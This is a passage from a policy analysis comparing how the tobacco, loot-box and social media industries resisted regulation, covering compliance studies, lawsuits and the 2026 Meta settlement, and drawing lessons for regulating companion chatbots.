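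The documents then supported a federal case in which Judge Gladys Kessler ruled, in 2006, that the major cigarette companies had violated racketeering law. She barred them from rebuilding the organisations they had dissolved. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009, finding that the companies had known their statements were false and intended to deceive.

The international response was to limit the industry's access to government. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which had 180 parties by 2016, commits governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under the article's guidelines, governments should not let anyone who works for the industry serve on a body that sets tobacco or public health policy. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and the 2009 Act gave the industry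 three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

Article 5.3 rests on the view that the tobacco industry's interests and public health cannot be reconciled. That view is easier to defend for cigarettes than for companion chatbots, which may help some users. Attachment to a chatbot may also resemble nicotine addiction only in part. Regulators also need technical information that only the chatbot companies hold, though they can demand it without giving a company a seat on the committee.

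### The policy dystopia model

Ulucanlar and colleagues looked for a pattern in these episodes by coding 65 published studies of how the industry fought tobacco taxes and marketing restrictions. They separated the industry's arguments from its actions. They called the result the "policy dystopia model" because the arguments combine into a story in which a health measure fails and leaves the whole society worse off.

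The model includes both the content of each argument and the voice that suits it. The table lists some of the arguments, with the number of studies in which the researchers found each one.

| Argument | Voice | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| The government is unreasonable or unaccountable | Concerned citizen | 21 |
| The policy hurts poor people most | Social reformer | 15 |
| The policy will increase smuggling | Law enforcer | 14 |
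| The policy will cost jobs and sales in the wider economy | Economist | 10 |
| The policy will backfire and harm health | Public health analyst | 9 |
| The policy will not work | Public health analyst | 8 |
| The evidence is not good enough | Scientist | 6 |
| Compliance will cost the company too much | Business owner | 3 |

The last row is telling. Companies seldom complained about their own compliance costs and talked instead about costs to everybody else.

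The model sorts the industry's actions into five groups: building coalitions, managing information, taking part directly in lawmaking, going to court and, in some cases, assisting the smuggling trade that companies warned about. R.J. Reynolds set up an anti-smuggling front group while one of its affiliates maintained smuggling networks in Canada, and the industry used the smuggling problem to get a tax rise reversed. The actions and arguments supported each other. British American Tobacco staff advised using trade-law arguments to lobby governments even when those arguments were inconclusive.

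The researchers also ranked the industry's goals. Companies most wanted to defeat a proposal and, failing that, to delay or weaken it. They also tried to block future rules. If a law passed anyway, they tried to overturn it or get round it. In Malaysia, they got round the law by advertising fashion and music businesses that used cigarette brand colours.

*Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions*, a study of Scotland by other researchers, uses the same model, so the model has some use beyond tobacco. It also has limits, which Ulucanlar and colleagues partly acknowledge. Many of the studies behind it concern events decades ago, mostly in rich countries, and the team began from the premise that the industry's interests conflict with public health. A larger problem is that the model classifies arguments by how they are used, whether or not they are true. The argument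 that cigarette taxes fall more heavily on poor smokers, for example, is true. If a chatbot company warns that an age check will threaten adults' privacy, the model can identify the type of argument, but judging whether the company is right requires evidence about age checks.

### Does technology money work like tobacco money?

Some researchers see the same pattern in the funding of AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2020 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology firms with tobacco companies. It found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point taken money from large technology firms or worked for them. It also compares a major 2019 AI conference to a hypothetical leading health policy conference paid for largely by tobacco companies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) draw on the paper in *Pitfalls of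 Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

Casper and colleagues add that calls for more evidence before regulating can serve the same purpose as the tobacco industry's calls for more research. They set a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also criticise a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy because five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not list. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

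The comparison has weaknesses. Similar wording does not prove that the motives are similar, and Casper and colleagues caution that the people who call for evidence are a diverse group who often disagree. More than 7,000 publications on smoking and health also existed before Congress debated the label. Much of the research on companion chatbots, by contrast, consists of short experiments and audits from the past few years, so asking for more is not in itself a delaying tactic.

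Funding across a whole discipline is also weaker evidence than the tobacco documents. Technology firms hire computer scientists to build products, and a grant for work on faster chips gives its holder little reason to play down the harms of chatbots. The case against TIRC relied on private papers that contradicted the companies' public promises, and *The Grey Hoodie Project* had no such papers.

The concern applies mainly to large firms. Character.AI was already losing money and could hardly have afforded a research programme like TIRC's. OpenAI, Google and Meta could afford one. They also hold the conversation records that independent researchers would need to study attachment over months or years, so they could influence the evidence just by deciding who sees those records.

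## Loot boxes: odds disclosure and self-regulation in place of bans

A loot box is a video game purchase with random contents. The player pays real money, or a virtual currency that costs real money, before finding out what is inside. The term also covers card packs, prize wheels and the character draws known as gacha, which work the same way.

Lawmakers have considered much the same rules for loot boxes as for companion chatbots. These rules would require a company to tell players the odds, keep minors from buying, or remove the feature. Researchers can download a game and check what it does, without waiting for lawsuits to release company documents as they did with tobacco. They have measured how often companies followed the rules the industry offered in place of a law.

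### How a random purchase earns money

Suppose a box costs $3 and has a 1% chance of containing the character a player wants (both numbers are invented). A player will need 100 boxes on average, at a total cost of $300. Half of players will have the character after 69 boxes, but one in ten will still lack it after 229, having spent $687. Few people would pay $300 for the character in a shop, but a random draw lets the company collect small sums from many players and large sums from the few who keep trying.

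Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, found paid loot boxes in 83 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK in January 2024. *What are the odds*, an earlier study of British games, notes that Apple takes a commission of 15% to 30% on every loot box sale and also writes and polices its store's rule on disclosing odds.

### How disclosure became the alternative to a ban

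Loot boxes became a political issue in November 2017, when Electronic Arts (EA) released *Star Wars Battlefront II*. Players who had paid full price for the game found that its boxes contained upgrades that helped them beat other players. After an outcry, EA switched off in-game purchases just before the official launch.

In April 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator, the Gaming Commission, concluded that paid loot boxes were already illegal. Under Belgian law a game is gambling if players stake something and can win or lose at least partly by chance, even if the prize has no cash value. The regulator therefore needed no new legislation. Xiao explains in *Breaking Ban* that it effectively banned paid loot boxes by threatening to prosecute companies. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research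 study*.

The Dutch regulator tried something similar in 2019, when it imposed penalties of up to €10 million on EA over the player packs in its FIFA football games. The country's highest administrative court cancelled the penalties in March 2022 because it saw the packs as part of a football game that depends mainly on skill, not as a separate game of chance. This meant EA could defeat the penalties without a change in the law.

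In the United States, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in May 2019 with two Democratic co-sponsors. It would have banned loot boxes in games aimed at minors, and in other games whose makers knew or should have known that minors were playing. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents the American game industry, replied that several countries did not class loot boxes as gambling and that parents already had tools to control spending.

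At a public FTC workshop on loot boxes that August, the association announced that Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony would require new games on their consoles to disclose either the odds or the relative rarity of random items. Hawley's bill never reached a committee vote. The timing suggests that the industry offered disclosure to head off a ban, but most bills in Congress fail, and this one might well have failed without the offer.

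The industry could also point to its labels. In 2018 its American ratings board introduced a notice for all in-game purchases. In 2020 the board and its European counterpart, PEGI, added the words "Includes Random Items" for games with loot boxes.

Britain made the choice between law and self-regulation most openly. In 2019 a parliamentary committee recommended that companies should not sell loot boxes to children. The government then asked for evidence and received more than 32,000 responses to a survey of players and parents, and 50 submissions from companies, researchers and others, according to the *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes* from the culture department, DCMS. In July 2022 the government decided not to amend the Gambling Act 2005, which defines a prize as money or something worth money, and asked the industry to improve its own protections.

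DCMS convened a working group of private companies and other bodies to write the rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *New UK principles and guidance on loot boxes published* (2023). Ukie, the British games industry's trade association, published the resulting 11 principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them.

The decision was a victory for the industry, but the government also had a practical reason for it. The Gambling Commission would have needed much more money and staff to police thousands of games, many from small foreign companies. The government also said it "will not hesitate to consider legislative options" if protections did not improve.

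The principles added fewer new obligations than their number suggests. Xiao and Lund point out that British advertising rules already required companies to disclose that a game contained loot boxes, and that Apple had required them to publish odds since at least 2019. Of the three principles the researchers could test, only the one on parental consent was new. As quoted in CMS's *Loot boxes*, it asked companies to "effectively restrict" under-18s from getting a paid loot box without a parent's knowledge or consent.

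### The argument about cause

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018), a survey of 7,422 players, found that people with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Other researchers replicated the result. A 2021 meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues put the correlation between loot box spending and problem gambling severity at about 0.26, meaning that one statistically explains about 7% of the variation in the other.

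The correlation has at least three possible explanations. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling problems, people who already have them might be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsivity might produce both. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark later followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent money on loot boxes were more likely to start gambling. This makes it less likely that gambling always comes first, but impulsivity could still explain the result.

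Companies and trade associations correctly stressed that correlation does not prove cause. EA's representative told the British committee in 2019 that the company preferred to call loot boxes "surprise mechanics", and compared them to toys with a hidden prize. The committee saw the same uncertainty as a reason for companies to keep loot boxes out of children's games until somebody showed they were safe for children.

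In 2022 the government found an association between loot boxes and gambling harms but no established causal link. It put the burden of proof on those who wanted a law, though the evidence could not settle which side should bear it. Still, a government has some reason to act when a company earns most from people with gambling problems, even if its product did not cause those problems. The same reasoning would apply to a companion app that earned most from its loneliest users.

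According to Xiao and Lund, the industry never measured the effect of its earlier protections, such as odds disclosure and labels, though it could easily have done so even while the harm from loot boxes was uncertain. Before collecting their results, Xiao and Lund invited DCMS and Ukie to state what compliance rate would be good enough. Both declined, so it remained unclear how low compliance would have to be for the government to carry out its threat to legislate.

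### How many games followed the rules

Xiao, a researcher in video-game law, has tested compliance with most of these rules, sometimes with colleagues. The studies typically involve playing each of the highest-grossing games to look for loot boxes, then checking whether the company has done what the rule requires.

| Rule | Who made it | Games examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium: no paid loot boxes | Regulator, under gambling law | 100 highest-grossing iPhone games, mid-2022 | 82% still sold them |
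| China: publish the odds | Government | High-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes | 95.6% published them |
| UK: publish the odds | Apple | 75 high-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes, mid-2021 | 64% published them |
| Google Play: carry the ratings label | Ratings boards | 100 games known to contain loot boxes, January 2023 | 29% carried it |
| UK: get a parent's consent | Ukie | High-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes, from July 2024 | 0% did so |
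| UK: disclose loot boxes in the store listing | Ukie | 81 high-grossing iPhone games with loot boxes, from July 2024 | 23.5% did so |
| UK: publish odds for every loot box | Ukie | The same 81 games | 8.6% did so |

Belgium's ban had little visible effect on iPhone games. *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) found loot boxes in 82% of the highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium, close to the 75% and 83% found in 2021 and 2024 in Britain, which had no ban. The Belgian justice minister accepted the finding. Xiao and Lund attribute the failure to the regulator having only enough money and staff to monitor traditional gambling. Companies that obeyed the ban gave up their Belgian sales while competitors kept theirs.

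In December 2024, Belgium's regulator admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce", according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a project page that records what happened after the research. The regulator added that a ban was not desirable. A month later, an Antwerp court held in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes were still illegal. It also referred the dispute to the European Union's Court of Justice, but the two sides settled before the EU court could rule.

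Legal force did seem to help with odds disclosure. GamesIndustry.biz's *How should the UK video game industry self-regulate loot boxes* compares China's disclosure rate of 95.6% with the 64% achieved in Britain under Apple's own rule. The countries differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. Chinese companies also tended to put the odds where players would struggle to find them, so a company can obey a disclosure rule and still leave most customers uninformed.

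The precision of the disclosure also matters. In its British football app, EA gave the chance of some rewards as "<1%", which Ukie's rules allowed. After South Korea replaced self-regulation with a law, EA disclosed 0.045%. A player told "<1%" might expect to open a little over 100 packs to get one of these rewards, but at 0.045% the average is more than 2,200. Another game, *Guns of Glory*, gave only phrases such as "Very Low Chance".

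Labels did badly partly because of a loophole. *Beneath the label* reports the 71 missing labels on Google Play, and Xiao and Lund explain that the ratings boards and app stores exempted some older games. The market changes slowly, so the exemption covers many of the games people play. Some companies added labels after researchers complained.

### Who was supposed to enforce the British principles?

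In July 2023 Ukie warned that companies that ignored the principles could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores. But the principles gave Ukie no power to impose either penalty. App stores and ratings boards could enforce parts of the principles through their contracts with companies, but no one could enforce the new requirement for parental consent.

In June 2024, a few weeks before the principles took effect, Xiao and Lund sent Ukie and DCMS a list of 81 games that broke the rules on disclosing loot boxes or odds, with screenshots, to test whether anyone would act. All 81 were still on sale after the deadline. Of the 72 that had failed to mention loot boxes in their store listing and still sold loot boxes, 11 had added a notice. None of the 70 that had failed to publish all their odds had fixed the problem.

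Even the improvement in store listings seems to have had little to do with Ukie. Of the 68 games that researchers had examined before, 19 disclosed their loot boxes, while none of the 13 they examined for the first time did. Xiao had filed complaints with advertising regulators in several countries, and some companies changed their listings after receiving a complaint. Regulators can therefore get results without heavy penalties by contacting companies individually, but in these cases a researcher had to prompt the regulators.

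Companies that had helped write the principles broke them too. For example, EA did not publish some of the odds in *Golf Clash*, and Activision Blizzard King did not mention loot boxes in the listing for *Call of Duty: Mobile*. Xiao and Lund argue that Ukie damaged the reputation of its whole membership to protect the few large companies that profit from loot boxes. Olson's theory would predict something like this inside a trade association, because those few companies have the most at stake.

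Ukie rejected the study. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*, Ukie said it was "not a regulator" and objected that the study used a narrow sample, covered one platform, ignored parental controls and lacked peer review. The last objection is wrong, since Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025) records a round of review, and the researchers had published their methods in advance. Xiao and Lund accept that their results cover only popular iPhone games, but expect less popular ones to do worse.

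The objection about parental controls is stronger. Apple's "Ask to Buy" feature lets parents approve each purchase, and the study did not count it. If it satisfies the principle, the finding of 0% for parental consent means little. Xiao and Lund reply that parents usually see a request for virtual currency, such as a bag of gems, and never learn that their child then spent it on loot boxes. They also found a game whose maker asked customers not to use the feature because the game did not support it. The objection does not affect the figures for store listings and odds.

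Ukie's definition of a loot box was also too broad. It covered a *Minecraft* add-on that nobody had meant to regulate, in which players fight monsters that drop random items. Companies could fairly complain about that, although Xiao and Lund say nearly all the loot boxes they recorded were clearly designed to bring in repeated payments.

Belgium's ban and Britain's principles failed for much the same reason. Companies were supposed to change a profitable product, but nobody had the means to check thousands of games and penalise offenders. A limit on emotional manipulation by companion chatbots would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to read conversations instead of store pages.

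### The rules in late 2026

British government research published on 4 December 2026 supports much of the criticism. It surveyed more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children. According to DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes, and the industry's protections had "not been fully effective". Parental controls were widely available, as Ukie had said, but a third of parents lacked even a basic understanding of loot boxes. The research is not wholly separate from the earlier study, since Xiao has declared paid consultancy work for PUBLIC, the company that managed the government research.

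Ministers responded with another voluntary programme. Ukie agreed to lead the industry in improving age assurance, information, awareness of the risks and monitoring. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress lags. The government made a similar threat in July 2022. For more than four years since, companies have been able to keep selling loot boxes to minors without a new law, even though self-regulation has worked badly.

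Other governments have gone further. In January 2025 the US FTC announced a settlement in which the company behind *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement bars the company from selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent and requires it to disclose odds and the real cost of its virtual currencies. These terms resemble Ukie's principles and bind only that company, but the FTC can enforce them in court.

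Brazil passed a law in September 2025 that bans loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them, starting in March 2026. In February 2026 New York's attorney general sued Valve, the maker of *Counter-Strike*, alleging that its loot boxes were illegal gambling. Players can sell the items they win, sometimes for large sums, which makes it easier to argue that the prizes have monetary value.

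The European Commission proposed the widest rules on 11 November 2026, in a draft consumer law called the Digital Fairness Act. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), adults could still buy loot boxes, but companies would have to show the odds and let players switch loot boxes off. Companies could not sell loot boxes in games directed at minors, or to any player they knew "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Adults could also turn off features that encourage compulsive play, such as rewards for logging in on consecutive days, which several companion apps use too.

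The draft addresses the weakness that undid the Belgian ban. EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes how the Commission could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and member governments must still agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

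Two European trade associations have called the draft "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" and warned that it would mean "game over" for the industry in Europe, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Consumer groups welcomed the draft. Much of the dispute is about which games count as directed at minors. The draft would let officials use age ratings as evidence, and the trade associations say this would in practice cover every game rated below 18.

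If they are right, a regulator could use the industry's own label as evidence against a games company, whereas cigarette companies used their warning label as a defence in court. Since June 2026, PEGI has rated games with paid random items at least 16, which moved *EA Sports FC* up from 3. Petrov points out that a game rated 16 would still fall under the ban, so a company would need a rating of 18 to keep selling card packs in Europe.

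## Social media: delay, court challenges and moving the duty elsewhere

Games companies kept loot boxes legal in most countries partly by promising to regulate themselves. American social media companies made similar promises, and also opposed a federal bill, sued states that passed their own laws, and backed laws that would make app stores check users' ages. These efforts mostly succeeded until 2026. The last broad federal law on children's use of the internet dates from 1998, and it mainly limits the data that companies collect from children under 13.

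### The bill that passed 91–3

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from Facebook (now Meta). Five months later Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Its main provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders, depression and compulsive use.

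The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, in a package with new privacy rules. A House committee approved a weaker version that September, but House leaders never scheduled a vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the duty of care would lead platforms to censor lawful posts to avoid penalties. The American Civil Liberties Union and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, shared this concern. Some conservatives expected regulators to use the duty against anti-abortion posts, and some LGBT groups expected officials to use it against material about gender and sexuality. Several of the LGBT groups dropped their opposition in early 2024, after the sponsors took enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general.

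Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than in any earlier year. Lobbying disclosures don't give an amount for each bill, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this Meta spent on KOSA. Bereaved parents supported the bill and carried photographs of their children to hearings. Microsoft, Snap and X also endorsed it, and Microsoft spent about $10 million on federal lobbying that year. Baumgartner and colleagues had found the same mix of rich and poor allies on other issues. The opponents' main advantage was that they could stop the bill if a few House leaders didn't act on it.

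The House passed its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267–117 on 29 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill requires "reasonable policies" rather than a duty of care to address harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and it requires parental controls for AI chatbots. A late compromise allowed states to pass stricter laws. Blumenthal had already called the revised text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

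The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). That left the two chambers divided over whether to require companies to "exercise reasonable care", according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). Companies have good reason to resist those words, because a court could apply a duty of care to a design feature that no legislator had thought of, while a company can meet a requirement for policies partly with paperwork. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor quoted by Roll Call, thinks the House bill would help companies defend themselves in court.

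### Suing the states

While Congress stalled, states passed laws, and NetChoice challenged many of them on First Amendment free-speech grounds. Its suit over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act shows that a challenge can delay a law for a long time, even one that legislators passed unanimously.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act in September 2022, and it was due to take effect in July 2024. It applied to online services that under-18s were likely to use. Companies had to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, set strong privacy defaults, and assess in writing whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. Fines could reach $2,500 for each affected child, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional.

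NetChoice sued in December 2022. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act in September 2023, before it took effect, because she thought it probably violated the First Amendment.

California appealed, and in August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Freeman about the written assessments. It reasoned that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on which content might harm children and then to act as its censors. But it lifted the rest of the injunction. The Supreme Court had ruled a month earlier, in another NetChoice case, that a court must consider a law's full range of applications before striking it down entirely, and Freeman had not done that.

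She then redid the analysis and blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, this time because of its scope. To decide whether children are likely to use a service, an official has to look at what the service publishes, so in her view the law regulated companies according to their content. California appealed again. A year after the Act's planned start, the state still could not enforce any of it.

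NetChoice also persuaded judges to block laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Utah that required age checks or a parent's consent for social media accounts. It had less success in 2025. In August the Supreme Court refused to block a similar Mississippi law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In September the Ninth Circuit left most of a 2024 California law on addictive feeds in place.

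These suits differ from lobbying because a judge has to explain a decision and a company can't win by being owed a favour. Some of the laws had real constitutional problems. But delay is worth money to a company even if it eventually loses, and companies can share the legal costs through an association.

### Sending the age check to the app store

In November 2023 Meta proposed that app stores get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloads an app. Apple and Google, which run the two main stores, would do most of this work and take much of the blame for mistakes. Meta argued that parents would rather approve apps in one place than deal with dozens of companies, and that the stores often already know a customer's age.

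Apple and Google replied that app stores would have to send children's ages to developers that didn't need them, such as the maker of a weather app. Google also accused Meta of trying to offload its responsibilities. Both sides had a reasonable point and a financial interest in the outcome.

Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect. California adopted a milder version in October 2025, in which parents enter a child's age when they set up a device, without having to show identification. Google and Meta supported it.

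A coalition called the Digital Childhood Alliance campaigned for the stricter laws in state capitals. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the funding, that Meta was helping to pay for it. The coalition's director had acknowledged to Louisiana legislators that it took money from technology companies, but would not name them. If the report is right, the Alliance was a front group at least in its funding, with Meta as the bootlegger in Yandle's terms and the campaigners as the Baptists. Unlike the National Smokers Alliance, however, it had many member organisations that predated it and wanted age checks for their own reasons.

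Meta would still have some duties under app-store age checks. Once a store sends Instagram data showing that a user is 14, Meta can no longer deny knowing it, so any duty that depends on actual knowledge applies. Small companion apps might gain more than Meta would, because they would receive users' ages without having to build or buy an age-check system.

### The verdicts of 2026

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so families, school districts and states sued over how the companies had designed their products and what they had told the public. Summing up the argument, California's lawyer later told the court that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm (Fortune, 2026).

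The approach survived the companies' early attempts to have the cases dismissed. In a 2024 order reproduced by FindLaw, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of the states' claims but let much of their consumer-protection case proceed. She wrote that the alleged campaign of deception about addiction and mental harm "fits readily" within state laws on deceptive practices.

A New Mexico jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman, known as KGM, who testified that she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta had to pay 70%. Google objected that YouTube was "a responsibly built streaming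 platform, not a social media site" (Good Morning America, 2026). General-purpose AI firms can make a similar argument by saying that an assistant is not a companion.

Six million dollars is very little to either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits were pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs (an invented number) each won as much, the total would be $12 billion. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address harms to young people. EPIC, a privacy organisation, put the whole judgment at nearly $1 billion.

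### A settlement that depends on Meta's rivals

On 18 August California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Eight days into the trial Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

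Some of the terms become stricter if Meta's competitors accept similar ones. The table takes its terms from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and uses the lower published figure for the guaranteed payment.

| | Meta alone | If competitors are bound too |
|---|---|---|
| **Payments to the states over ten years** | About $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
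| **Default daily limit for under-18s** | Two hours | One hour |
| **Default overnight block for under-18s** | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

Officials and Meta gave different totals. *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’* (Gioino, 2026) reports guaranteed amounts from $12.1 billion to $12.7 billion, while Meta's total was $18 billion. Meta was probably including a separate agreement with Texas, since the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives about $18 billion for the two deals together. Even the larger total is less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

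Parents can lift the time limit and the overnight block. Meta must also hide like counts from under-18s, remove cosmetic-surgery filters for them, offer them a feed without personalised recommendations, and introduce age assurance. An independent auditor will check compliance. But experts quoted in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) said that the auditor's recommendations are not binding, the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential, and Meta can keep infinite scroll. New Mexico's attorney general objected that the deal omits protections his state had already won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

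The condition about competitors matters most for lobbying. As Bansal and Hendrix explain, TikTok, YouTube and Snap can meet it by settling, by complying voluntarily in a way others can verify, or by coming under a state or federal law with equivalent duties. States therefore stand to receive about $5 billion more if Meta's rivals come under such laws. Meta would pay that money, but teenagers who reached their limit on Instagram could no longer move to a less restricted app. Within hours of the announcement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits.

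Gioino contrasts this with the 1998 tobacco settlement, which reduced the companies' payments if they lost market share to manufacturers that had not signed. Jess Nall, a lawyer who has long defended technology companies, told Gioino that the condition also supports Meta's argument that no one can attribute a teenager's distress to one platform when teenagers use several. Like Philip Morris in 2009, Meta came to want rules for its whole industry, though only after losing in court.

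The settlement also covers new competitors. An app that resembles the existing platforms, has at least 5 million teenage users and holds their attention for 30 minutes a day over four months could undo the finding that the whole industry has adopted the rules. A companion chatbot could meet the time requirement, but whether it resembles Instagram would be open to legal dispute.

### New bans in California and abroad

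On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a package of child-safety laws, including a chatbot law. AB 1709, also in the package, bans companies from offering addictive feeds to anyone under 16. Another law lets the state penalise large social media companies by up to $1 million per child if their negligence harms children, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Meta objected to the ban on addictive feeds on the grounds that Meta uses personalisation to choose content that is suitable for teenagers as well as content they enjoy. The settlement requires Meta only to offer teenagers a feed without personalisation, so the California law goes further on this point.

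Other countries have banned social media accounts for young people or moved to do so. Australia's ban for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. Denmark's government had announced a plan to ban accounts for under-15s a month earlier, and France's National Assembly voted for a similar ban in January 2026.

### Attention, documents or liability?

Public worry came before the leaked documents and the lawsuits. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. Internal research leaked in 2021 and prompted a bipartisan group of attorneys general to investigate. States sued in 2023, and the first verdicts came in 2026.

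Public attention helped the bill win 91 votes in the Senate in 2024, but the House did not vote on it, and no federal law passed. The documents Haugen disclosed were not enough to bring about a settlement, which came nearly five years later. Meta agreed to a daily time limit and an overnight block five months after the first verdicts, during a trial that threatened much larger penalties. The timing suggests that liability changed Meta's position.

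But liability depended on the other two. According to EPIC, the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, and most state attorneys general are elected, so they notice what worries voters. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, credits both the evidence emerging at the trial and the bills then pending in California. The 2026 trials also made thousands of new documents public, as OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) describes, and lawmakers can use them to write further rules.

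The timing is weaker evidence of what moved legislators. Both chambers of Congress acted after the March verdicts, but 2026 was also an election year. CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans* (2026) describes Senate candidates from both parties in Texas attacking social media's effects on children. Australia's parliament passed its ban in November 2024, before the verdicts, and California passed its design code in 2022.

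American legislators were thus willing to act well before any verdict, but they could not get past a few House leaders and the First Amendment. A settlement needs no vote in Congress, and because Meta consented to the terms, the states did not have to win a free-speech case over them. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* calls the result a framework that lawmakers "long sought but could not require". However, this route requires a defendant that can pay. The states could get billions from Meta over ten years, but very little from a bankrupt companion company.

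### How much harm do researchers find?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that existing research had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. Many independent researchers would agree. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 355,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. The correlation between loot box spending and problem gambling is much stronger.

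Twenge and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt replied that some effects are larger than this average, which combines television with social media and boys with girls. Associations are stronger for girls who use social media heavily, but this may be partly because unhappy girls go online more.

Experiments can separate cause from effect more clearly. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by a similarly small amount. Neither study tested young teenagers on today's apps. In December 2023 the US National Academies concluded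 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

Meta's own research was less damning than many headlines suggested. Its researchers wrote in the best-known slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, but the figure covered only girls who already had such issues and was based on their own accounts. Plaintiffs made a more serious allegation in court filings that became public in November 2025. They said that people in a 2020 Meta study who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the project. Meta said that the study's method was flawed.

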